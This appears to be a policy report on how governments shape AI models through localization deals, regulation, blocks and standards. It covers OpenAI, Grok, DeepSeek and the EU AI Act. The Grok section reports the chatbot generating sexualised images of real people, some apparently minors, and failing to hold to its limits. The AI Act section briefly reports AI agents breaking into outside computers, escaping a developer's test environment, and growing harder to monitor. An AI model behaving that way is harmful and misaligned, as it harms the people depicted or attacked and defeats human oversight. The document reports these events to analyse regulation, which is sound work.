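OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) explains that governments keep asking for AI that suits their language, laws and values, not just a translated product. ChatGPT may adopt a local language, accent or tone. It may also leave out content that local law forbids, but it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also point out any information OpenAI adds for a country. Localization must not change "the substance or balance of facts presented".

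Under these rules, ChatGPT could discuss Kashmir in Hindi and in a style that Indians find natural, but it would still have to explain Pakistan's claim. If Indian law banned a map, ChatGPT could leave it out but would have to tell the user that it had.

Some limits apply to every version of OpenAI's models, whoever buys it. These "red-line principles" rule out using the models to help with persecution, mass surveillance or weapons of mass destruction, to manipulate people, or to erode their participation in civic life.

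The rules about facts and notices cover much less. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) applies them only to products OpenAI offers directly to consumers. It encourages, but does not require, organisations with their own ChatGPT subscriptions and customers who build on OpenAI's models to follow the same rules. A ministry with its own version might therefore leave out information without telling anyone.

The Spec forbids localization from overriding its main rules, except to comply with the law. So a government that passes a law can obtain more than one that only asks. If India made it illegal to call Kashmir disputed, OpenAI could remove the phrase for Indian users, regardless of how many there were.

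OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), but the limits on localization appear to have survived. The 2025 Spec lists them among its red-line principles, which Mowshowitz (2026) found unchanged when he compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He also found that the highest-ranking rules, which no customer can override, now put more emphasis on obeying applicable laws, a change that probably helps governments that legislate.

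The new Spec also tells models to follow relevant social norms by default, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). If the relevant norms are those of the user's country, ChatGPT might become more reserved about sex in one place and blunter about a bad boss in another, without any government asking.

### Estonia, the UAE and India

OpenAI has adapted its products for several countries, which had very different things to offer in return.

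| Country | What OpenAI made or planned | What the country offered | Released? | Who gets the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | A tutor built on ChatGPT | A whole school system in which to study it | Yes, in January 2026 | Estonian students |
| UAE | A version of ChatGPT for the government | Investment, data centres and a long partnership | Still in development in February 2026 | The Emirati government |
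| India | A test of knowledge about Indian culture | ChatGPT's second-largest market | Yes, in November 2025 | Possibly users everywhere |
| India | A cheaper subscription | The same market | Yes, in August 2025 | Indians first, then users elsewhere |

Estonia's tutor is much like the one in the Chilean example. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, if a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, and the programme keeps testing the app against them and adjusting it. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons. It can also recognise signs that a student is in trouble and suggest Estonian support services.

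AI Leap, the foundation that runs the programme, has its own staff to revise the app's instructions in response to feedback. Thian reports in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the foundation is also pressing its suppliers for localized safety rules for under-18s. Without such rules, a model might tell an Estonian teenager to call 911, when the emergency number in Estonia is 112.

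Money does not explain why Estonia got its tutor, since the whole programme had a pilot-year budget of €4 million, half of it from private partners. Widespread use doesn't explain it well either. Estonia has about one ChatGPT account for every four citizens, according to The Innovator's *Estonia's AI Leap*, but its population is under 1.4 million, so that is fewer than 350,000 accounts.

Estonia's main advantage was probably that it could put one app into all 154 of its upper secondary schools and measure the results. The University of Tartu is running a randomised trial of the app with Stanford and OpenAI. Estonia was the first national government to which OpenAI supplied the education version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI has since made such research part of its offer to other countries. OpenAI (2026) lists partners in seven more countries, including Greece, Kazakhstan and Jordan, and announces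 that Singapore is joining them.

Estonia obtained all this while adopting AI quite cautiously. It trained teachers first, and students had to wait until parliament created a legal basis for using AI in lessons. The government made OpenAI and Google agree to keep the programme's data in approved data centres and not to train their models on students' conversations. Estonia also does not try to maximise use. By March 2026, 7,700 of roughly 20,000 students had activated their accounts, and just under half of those 7,700 used the app each week. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reported that the programme was preparing to add vocational schools in September.

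The ban on training protects students' privacy, but it also keeps their conversations from affecting the shared model. The tutor's methods might still spread through OpenAI's work with other ministries, and AI Leap hopes they will. It would be hard to credit Estonia with the basic idea, though. In July 2025, six months before Estonian students got their app, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users worldwide a study mode that asks questions and offers hints.

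Estonians still worry about the underlying model. The University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics assessed the programme in the first half of 2026, and a summary published by AI Leap lists 12 risks. One is "value drift", in which an app that a foreign company controls conveys values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Another is that a tutor built with Estonia's own skills and computers might be worse and less secure. The education ministry had wanted a European model and negotiated with Mistral, but Mistral's product wasn't ready.

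In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that OpenAI was developing a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government with G42, an AI company chaired by the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser. This version would use the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to make these changes through extra post-training because training a new model would cost too much. The public in the UAE would still have the global ChatGPT, with notices where Emirati law restricted an answer.

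The UAE has nearly every advantage a country could have in dealing with OpenAI, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Its population uses AI more than any other country's but numbers only about 11 million. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Altman was seeking a further $50 billion from investors when Semafor published its report. G42 is also building a huge data centre with OpenAI and others. The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* dates the partnership between G42 and OpenAI to October 2023. Investment and computing power seem more likely than subscriptions to have persuaded OpenAI to build a special version.

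It is unclear whether OpenAI's rules would allow the monarchy's political line. The rule about the balance of facts would not apply to a version that only the government used. OpenAI has promised never to use its own hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective on purpose, but that promise also covers only its direct products. The red lines against manipulation would still apply. An official who uses the system to draft a press release in approved language is probably not manipulating anyone, but a ministry that uses it to answer citizens' questions about political prisoners might well be.

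India's influence came from its size. In November 2025 OpenAI released IndQA, a test of how well models understand Indian culture, and said it started with India partly because the country has so many ChatGPT users. The test has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, written with the help of 261 experts. OpenAI can use it to find weaknesses in the model that everyone uses, so here a large user base may have led to a global change. But the questions cover subjects such as food, history, law and literature, and like most of CARE's, they test knowledge of a culture more than its opinions.

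India was also the first country to get ChatGPT Go, a subscription that cost 399 rupees a month, and OpenAI later offered it worldwide. India's importance as a market made the product cheaper, much as it does in other industries.

None of these cases shows a country using adoption to change the values of the shared model. Localization may make such a change less likely, because a government with its own version has less reason to demand changes to the global one. This is good for people elsewhere, who might not want a chatbot that sides with the Emirati monarchy. A cautious country that never negotiates a local version therefore misses out on that version but gives up very little say over the global model.

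### How far an instruction can move a model

Many national versions will depend on written instructions, the cheapest way to adapt a model. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) tested how well a simple instruction works. They gave eight models a questionnaire used to compare national cultures, with questions on topics such as job security, obedience to company rules and time for fun. Each model took it 50 times with no instruction about culture and 50 times for each of six countries it was told to represent.

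The answers produce scores on six scales, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Luther and Brown measured how far a model was from a country by adding up the differences:

distance = sum over the six scales of |model's score − country's score|

A lower distance means that a model's answers were more like those of people in the country. Telling the eight models to represent a country reduced their total distance by 22% for India, 19% for Japan and 17% for China, but increased it by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. Every model told to represent France gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French. GPT-5, for example, had a distance of 159 from France and 75 from the United States.

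A French ministry that just told a model to be French might therefore get answers that are more American. Estonia has a better chance of success because its instructions concern teaching, and its staff can check each answer against 19 specific criteria. It would be much harder to write similar criteria for whether an answer is sufficiently French.

The distances themselves are rough. On the scale for acceptance of unequal power, the score is

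35(*m*₇ − *m*₂) + 25(*m*₂₀ − *m*₂₃) + a constant

where *m*₇ is the average answer to question 7, and so on. Answers run from 1 to 5, so if a model's average answer to question 7 rises by one point, its score rises by 35. A gap of 20 or 30 between two models could come from a modest difference on a single question. Much larger gaps are harder to dismiss.

### Do Chinese models spread Chinese values?

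The White House measures success in AI by market share, and some people believe that a supplier's values spread with its products. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for open models "founded on American values". According to The Decoder, both the United States and China are trying to spread their worldviews abroad through AI. If values do spread this way, a country's choice of supplier could matter more than how quickly it adopts AI.

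DeepSeek is a good test because it spread quickly to countries where American companies are weak. Microsoft estimated that in 2025 DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer services in the last three, so DeepSeek had little American competition there. Microsoft also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions, and that its market share was about 18% in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, and Microsoft thought partnerships with companies such as Huawei had helped it in Africa.

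On everyday values, Luther and Brown found almost the opposite of what the exporters' theory predicts. When they did not tell the models which country to represent, DeepSeek V3.1 was at a distance of 52 from the United States, closer than any American model. The older DeepSeek V3 was 97 from the United States and 314 from China. DeepSeek's models were the furthest from China of all the models.

Other suppliers' models did not match their home countries very well either. Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4 were closer to Iran than to the United States. The model from Mistral, a French company, was not close to France or any of the other five countries.

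Luther and Brown conclude that a model's culture comes from its training data, not its country of origin. They did not vary the training data, so their claim about its effect is less certain than their claim about origin. Llama and GPT-4 were presumably also trained on a lot of American text, and it is unclear why that would bring them culturally close to Iran. Differences in post-training might be part of the reason. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models from different developers are similar, which fits the finding that country of origin matters little.

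On Chinese politics, however, a model's nationality matters a great deal. Chinese law requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's app is known for refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer about a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. In 2025, American government testers reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The testers work for a rival government, but their result fits Pan and Xu's.

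These findings are compatible, because Luther and Brown's questionnaire covers work and private life but not Taiwan or Tiananmen. A Chinese model can get much of its general outlook from the same internet as other models, and its developer can then train it to be careful about subjects that matter to the Chinese government. An Ethiopian who asks DeepSeek how to deal with a difficult manager may get much the same advice as an American who asks ChatGPT, but if she asks about Taiwan, she may get the Chinese government's position.

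So a supplier spreads some values as it gains market share abroad, at least on subjects where its government insists on a position. If DeepSeek's share in Ethiopia doubled, more Ethiopians would get its answers about Taiwan, but they would have no more influence over those answers.

But they could change their own copy. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and in February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained one of them to answer questions that DeepSeek had taught it to avoid. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission or many users. An Ethiopian university with enough chips and skilled staff could do the same, and could change the model more than OpenAI's rules allow for ChatGPT. The change would reach only the people who used the university's version.

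## What changed when governments blocked or investigated AI systems

An Ethiopian university can retrain DeepSeek's open model, but only OpenAI can retrain ChatGPT. A government that dislikes how a closed system behaves therefore has to put pressure on the company. Since 2023, several governments have tried this by blocking a service or opening an inquiry. The few cases mostly concern privacy, sexual images and security, and none concerns a political question such as who Kashmir belongs to.

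### Grok and the undressed photos

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available in its own app and through an account on Musk's social network, X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and tell it to undress them. By early January it was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Euronews (2026). AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images. Over half showed people in minimal clothing, and about 2% of those people appeared to be minors.

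Governments reacted within days:

- On 5 January, the British media regulator Ofcom asked X to explain itself.
- On 10 January, Indonesia blocked Grok, and Malaysia did the same the next day.
- On 12 January, Ofcom opened a formal investigation.
- On 14 January, California's attorney general opened another. Later that day, X announced new restrictions.
- On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation of its own.

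India had also complained, and said X had removed thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts in response, according to Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026).

*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's announcement of 14 January, which combined a global change with a local one. For all users, the Grok account would stop editing photos of real people to put them in bikinis and other revealing clothing. X would also stop people from generating new images of real people in such clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". It also limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, to prevent anonymous abuse.

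X described the editing limit only as "technological measures", so it is unclear whether xAI retrained the model or put a filter in front of it. A filter seems more likely, because the limits applied to Grok on X but not everywhere people used the model.

The local limit depended on each country's law, and in January the law had gaps. According to the Jakarta Post's *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026), a Reuters report, British law already banned sharing intimate images without consent but did not yet ban making them. The EU's AI Act required people to label deepfakes but had no rule against nude images of adults. xAI did not name the places where it thought the images were illegal, so a British or German user couldn't tell from the announcement whether the local limit covered them.

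On 6 February it became illegal in Britain to create such an image or ask for one. If X kept its promise, that law would have extended the local limit to Britain without negotiation, regardless of how many Britons used Grok.

### How well the limits worked

The limits were incomplete from the start. Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images privately until the day of the announcement, and seemed to have stopped the next day "at least in certain geographies". Malaysia's communications minister said that same day that X's measures were "not done in totality". When the Commission opened its investigation, an official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission, according to BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X*.

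Later evidence is mixed. In May, Euronews described the restrictions as still in force. But Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images, even when users told it the people in them had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated that finding in October without saying when Reuters ran its tests. X seems to have kept its restrictions as a policy while Grok sometimes failed to follow them.

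It is hard to say how often it failed. Ofcom planned to test X and Grok in February and March using its own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation. Those tests could provide a good measure, but Ofcom's October update described no results for Grok.

### Who made X change course?

The Commission's formal investigation can't have caused the January restrictions, because it opened 12 days after X announced them. But the Commission had criticised xAI before that, and BHRRC's report credits European regulators with pushing X beyond its first response, which was to limit the tool to paying subscribers.

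Indonesia and Malaysia may also deserve some credit. They were the only governments in this group that had cut off X's users by 14 January. The two countries have roughly 320 million people, although far fewer would have used Grok, which had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users in total at the end of 2025. California, where xAI had its headquarters, acted on the day of the announcement. Twenty-eight campaign groups had also asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and X would have lost far more from being removed than it could lose in Indonesia.

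Because so much happened in five days, nobody can credit the global limit on editing to any one government. X might have made the same change if either Malaysia or Ofcom had done nothing. It probably helped that hardly any government would object to a worldwide limit on editing images to undress people, whereas some would object to a demand about Kashmir.

Some smaller changes are easier to attribute:

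- Malaysia kept its block after the announcement and said it would lift it once X could prevent the images. It restored access later in January. Indonesia followed at the start of February, on the condition that X prevented further misuse. It is unclear how much X changed for either country beyond what it had already announced.
- India got posts and accounts removed, which affected what was on X but not what Grok would produce.
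- Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving that the user was an adult. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it. The fault was not related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the investigation.

None of these results seems to have required heavy use of Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia could block it with little disruption because their people still had other chatbots, so X had good reason to believe the two governments would keep the blocks in place.

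A regulator may also want only a local change. When Ofcom opened its case, it said that platforms could protect people in the UK without stopping users elsewhere from seeing the same content, according to NEN's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery*. Ofcom enforces British law in Britain, so a filter for British users could satisfy it completely.

### Two inquiries without an ending

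Neither the British nor the EU investigation had produced a decision by early December 2026.

Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. But Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the law sets a high bar for blocking and that it would not do this routinely, because of the effect on free expression. It must also let X respond to any provisional findings before it decides. Indonesia's block took effect far sooner, though a government that blocks quickly is also more likely to make mistakes.

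British law limited the inquiry in another way. The Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other. It does not generally cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X handled Grok's images but not whether the separate Grok app had created illegal ones. Britain's privacy regulator opened its own investigation into X and xAI, including how xAI had developed Grok.

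In October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, including how X handles reports and complaints. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) makes no finding on the duties Ofcom set aside. Ofcom promises another update before the end of the year.

The EU investigation relies on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks they create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse images as a "low risk item".

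Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it that X should have included it in its reports. If the Commission agrees, other platforms will find it harder to leave AI systems out of theirs. The EU would then have more information about such systems everywhere, but that wouldn't by itself change how they behave. Vergnolle also doubts that Europe needs new laws if it won't enforce the ones it has.

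### A ban that arrived eleven months later

In May, EU lawmakers and member states nevertheless agreed to add a ban on "nudification" systems to the AI Act. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

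The ban also covers general image tools. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* reports that the agreement bars companies from selling systems for making such images, or any system that lacks reasonable safeguards against making them. It also bars users from making them with any system. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

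The safeguards developers choose will decide whether the EU's ban on nudifier apps affects people outside Europe. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026), which summarises a Wired report, the rules call for measures such as refusal training, content classification and abuse detection. Refusal training would normally change the model for everyone, but a developer can easily run a classifier for European accounts only.

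The EU's ban has so far had little visible effect on specialist nudification sites. Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz tested the ten most popular ones with an AI-generated photo of a woman. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine were still available in at least two EU countries on the day the ban took effect. Eight removed clothing, and six undressed the woman completely without asking for payment. The only protection was a box users ticked to say they had consent.

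It is too soon to judge the law after one day, and these sites are not frontier systems. xAI has much more to lose in Europe than they do. But enforcement may be uneven. Just before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

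### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy is a clearer test because it acted alone. At the end of March 2023, its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT in Italy, a country of about 59 million people.

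In April the Garante published a list of conditions for ChatGPT's return, and OpenAI had met enough of them by 28 April to switch it back on. The changes applied to different groups of people:

- Users in Italy had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.
- People across Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, got a form for objecting to the use of their data in training.
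- OpenAI published a fuller explanation of what it trained on and made it easier to find.

Three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI had also announced that users everywhere could turn off their chat history, which kept new conversations out of training. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told Reuters that the feature came from months of work and not from the Italian order. That may be true, since such a feature would be hard to design in a few weeks, but the order could still have affected when OpenAI released it.

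The right to object spread from Italy to the rest of Europe because the GDPR applies in every EU country. OpenAI could expect other regulators to ask for the same thing, and European data-protection authorities had already formed a joint task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI still offers an opt-out in 2026, in Europe and elsewhere.

These changes affected what OpenAI told people and what data it used, but not how ChatGPT answered questions. They may even have reduced Italy's influence over the answers, because Italians who opt out supply no conversations for training.

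In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its earlier conduct and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI appealed, saying the fine was disproportionate at nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

OpenAI's complaint about the fine implies that it earned only around €750,000 from Italy in that period. That revenue alone would have given Italy almost no leverage in 2023, yet OpenAI met its conditions within a month. The conditions were easy to meet, and OpenAI must have been thinking about future customers and the rest of the EU. This supports the view that a country can win concessions before it is a valuable market. But Italy asked for notices and forms, and it might have failed if it had asked for a separately trained model.

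### Four months of the AI Act

The AI Act gives the EU more direct power over frontier models. On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office started enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, notes that the Office can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests went to such providers, with extra questions for those whose models might pose a systemic risk. He had found the office very cooperative until then, and concludes that it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers,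 and appointed a scientific adviser to support testing.

The European Commission's tone changed after a series of incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, got into the computers of outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to get their "house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). Cornelißen notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

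By 9 October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, according to the German news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The companies had already supplied some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The Commission then asked in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

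### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the question is whether the law applies to a model that escapes from its developer's testing environment.

The text of the Act supports arguments on both sides. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. On that reading, a developer in California could test a dangerous model for months without having to explain itself to EU regulators. But the Act also requires developers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. An agent that breaks into a European company's computers during a test looks like that sort of risk.

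The broad reading seems stronger for a model that the developer already sells in Europe, or soon will, than for one that it keeps for its own use and never offers to Europeans. This matters because developers do most of the work that shapes a model's behaviour before anyone can buy it. If the narrow reading prevails, the EU can still set conditions for selling a model but will have much less control over a company's most capable unreleased systems.

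By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine, restriction or recall under these powers, and there was no public sign that its questions had changed how any model behaved. Claude's worldwide watermark came from rules on marking AI content, not from an investigation. OpenAI and Anthropic may well have tightened their safety practices after the incidents, but they had strong reasons to do so anyway, so their answers to the Commission might not show how much the EU had contributed.

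In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and two other organisations have urged EU leaders to use the stronger powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market, if the answers are inadequate. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those claims independently.

The US order against Anthropic in June cut off access to a model and led to a new safeguard within three weeks. The EU has so far only asked for information, over more than three months, so the two cases are not fully comparable. The EU might also get a quick response if it restricted a model, but that would take the model away from European companies, which may be one reason it started with questions.

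### The price of waiting for Muse

Strict rules can also make Europeans wait longer for new products. Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the United States in September 2026. *Meta's New Muse AI Agent is Now Available in the EU* (Giret, 2026) reported that it arrived there on 7 December, about three months later.

Meta's reason for waiting is unclear. Regulation is plausible, since it caused most of the delays in GovAI's study. But companies also launch at home first to find faults, arrange translations or save computing power. No regulator is known to have ordered Meta to delay Muse.

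It is also unclear whether Europeans got the same Muse. Earlier delayed launches had mixed results for Europeans. When Meta brought its previous assistant, Meta AI, to the EU in March 2025, it could chat but not generate images, which it could do in the United States. The delay of Google's Bard, which reached the EU in July 2023, brought some privacy protections. Ireland's data-protection regulator said that, after talks with the regulator, Google had made the product more transparent and given users more control.

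If Muse is the same inside and outside the EU, the EU has lost three months of use. If Meta changed how it handles Europeans' data, they may have gained something from the wait, but probably only a local change. The loss of influence is harder to estimate. During those three months, Meta learned from people outside the EU how often an agent should ask before buying something, or what it should do with a private message. Some of that behavior may now be hard to change. But three months is short compared with the five years Austria waited in the AI tutor example, and Europeans can start complaining about Muse now.

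The table gives approximate populations, because companies rarely publish their number of users in each country.

| Case | Instrument | Population | What changed | For whom | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, 2026 | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia | 285 million and 35 million | With the pressure below, limits on sexualised images | Editing limit for all users, generation limit only where illegal | Still in force in May, but Grok sometimes broke them |
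| Grok, 2026 | Inquiries in the UK, EU and California, complaints from India | 69 million, 450 million, 39 million and over 1.4 billion | As above, plus removed posts and better age checks on X | As above for Grok | UK and EU inquiries still open in December |
| Nudification ban, 2026 | EU law | 450 million | Little at first | – | Too early to tell |
| ChatGPT, 2023 | Italian order on personal data | 59 million | Age checks, privacy notices and a right to object to training | Age checks in Italy, right to object across Europe | Opt-out remains, but a court annulled the fine |
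| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Information requests under the AI Act | 450 million | No known change in any model | – | Questions continue |
| Muse, 2026 | No known order | 450 million | Launch about three months late | EU users | Delay over by 7 December |

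## Who sets technical standards, in telephony and in AI

A technical standard could specify how often an agent such as Muse asks before it buys something. Committees of engineers, companies and national bodies write formal standards, such as the one that sets the size of a bank card. De facto standards arise because so many people use them, as Microsoft's Word format did in offices.

A country could use either formal or de facto standards to influence AI. In a formal committee, its experts propose text, argue over it and vote. Formal standards are usually voluntary, but a law or a ministry's contract can require one, and a developer might then have to test its models in the way the committee chose. Nobody votes on a de facto standard. Its designer has the most influence over it, and each new user gives others a reason to use it. If a country's rate of adoption affects standard-setting at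 all, it should affect de facto standards.

### What AI standards cover

Most AI standards would not give a country much say over a model's opinions. The main international committee, SC 42, belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). They cover how organisations should manage AI, assess its impact, check the quality of training data and audit one another. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, sets out how a company should organise its oversight of AI but, like the EU's rules on paperwork, lets the developer decide what its model says about Kashmir.

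The committee's 2025 report *Beneficial AI systems* describes the benefits that people see in AI but does not specify which of them a model should pursue. A project on "nudging", listed in ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1/SC 42 Business Plan* (2024), comes closer to addressing how models behave, since it concerns how a system steers people's choices.

Values are more likely to enter through tests, because a test has to define a bad answer. MLCommons, an industry consortium that writes AI benchmarks, reports that two new ISO/IEC standards on testing refer to its work. If a standard cites a benchmark for dangerous requests, the people who wrote the benchmark have decided what a model should refuse. Developers everywhere might then train their models to pass.

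### Europe's slow agreement on GSM

Mobile telephony is a useful test of whether fast adopters set standards, because Europe, South Korea and Japan took such different routes.

In the early 1980s European countries were building mobile networks that did not work with one another. In 1982 their postal and telephone authorities set up the Groupe Spécial Mobile to design one digital system, which became GSM. In 1987 operators from 13 countries promised to build it and start service in 1991, and the European Community told its members to reserve the same radio frequencies. A Finnish operator opened the first network in July 1991.

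Nine years was slow, but the agreement created a large market before anyone had a product to sell. Manufacturers could design one phone for most of Europe, prices fell, and countries elsewhere could buy the system from several competing suppliers. By mid-2006, GSM and its third-generation successor had about 2 billion connections, roughly four-fifths of the world total.

Well under 1% of western Europeans had a mobile phone when the operators signed in 1987, so heavy use can't explain why Europe's system, GSM, won, though it may help explain which Europeans profited. The Nordic countries had shared an older network since 1981 and used mobile phones more than their neighbours. Their companies Nokia and Ericsson later sold much of the world's GSM equipment.

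GSM also spread the effects of a European political choice to other countries. European governments disagreed about how strong the encryption on calls should be, partly because their intelligence agencies wanted to listen in, and they compromised on a fairly weak cipher. Some countries outside Europe got an even weaker one. Callers in countries that had no part in the decision therefore had less privacy. An AI standard on how long an agent keeps records of what its user did could have a similar effect.

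### South Korea's bet and Japan's isolation

South Korea moved faster and took a bigger risk. In 1991 its state research institute began working with Qualcomm, then a small American company, on a new radio technology called CDMA. In 1993 the government made CDMA the country's only digital mobile standard, before any large network had used it. Service began in 1996, and the number of mobile subscribers grew from under 2 million at the end of 1995 to about 23 million four years later.

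Samsung and LG learned to make CDMA phones for their home market and then exported them. They built up patents, and their experience helped with third-generation networks, which also used forms of CDMA. By 2012 Samsung was selling more phones than Nokia.

But South Korea did not control the standard. Its manufacturers paid Qualcomm more than 5% of the price of each handset, and in 2006 CDMA had only about a seventh of the world's subscribers. The country gained so much from committing early because its companies built the equipment. Many countries use ChatGPT heavily, but far fewer of them are building anything comparable.

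Japan had the most advanced phones of the three, but they had the least influence abroad. It opened the first commercial cellular network in 1979. Its digital system, PDC, followed in 1993, but no other country adopted it. In 1999 the operator NTT DoCoMo launched i-mode, which gave people email, news and banking on their phones, and about 40 million Japanese were using it by the end of 2003. DoCoMo licensed i-mode to operators abroad, but it never became as popular there, and Britain's O2 and Australia's Telstra dropped it in 2007. Japanese manufacturers had designed their phones for Japanese networks, so they had little to sell elsewhere.

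Japan lacked foreign partners who had a reason to use its system, though it was neither slow nor badly coordinated at home. For the next generation, DoCoMo worked with Nokia and Ericsson, and the resulting standard spread much more widely.

One Japanese invention, emoji, did spread beyond Japan. Japanese operators had put these small pictures on their phones in the late 1990s. When Apple brought the iPhone to Japan in 2008, it added emoji for customers there, and Google added them to Gmail. Engineers at both companies then asked the Unicode Consortium, which gives every written character a number that computers recognise, to include emoji in its standard. The consortium added them in 2010, and Apple soon offered them worldwide.

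Apple's adoption of emoji is probably the best example in telephony of ordinary users changing a global product. Japanese customers were valuable enough for Apple to make a local change, and the change became global because a message sent from one country has to be readable in another. It also burdened nobody, since a Brazilian who disliked emoji could ignore them. That would not be true of a model trained to take Japan's side in a dispute.

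### Why some countries do well in committees

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that a country's influence in international standards bodies depends less on its size or technical skill than on how well its domestic institutions fit the international ones. ISO and the IEC accept one member body per country. European countries mostly have a single national body that brings companies together early, agrees a position and sends someone to argue for it. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations, so American companies often heard about proposals late and came to negotiations divided.

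Their evidence includes surveys of companies on both sides of the Atlantic, and a comparison with accounting standards makes it more convincing. The Americans had the advantage in accounting, where the United States had a single strong national body and much of continental Europe did not. Neither general American weakness nor market size would explain that reversal.

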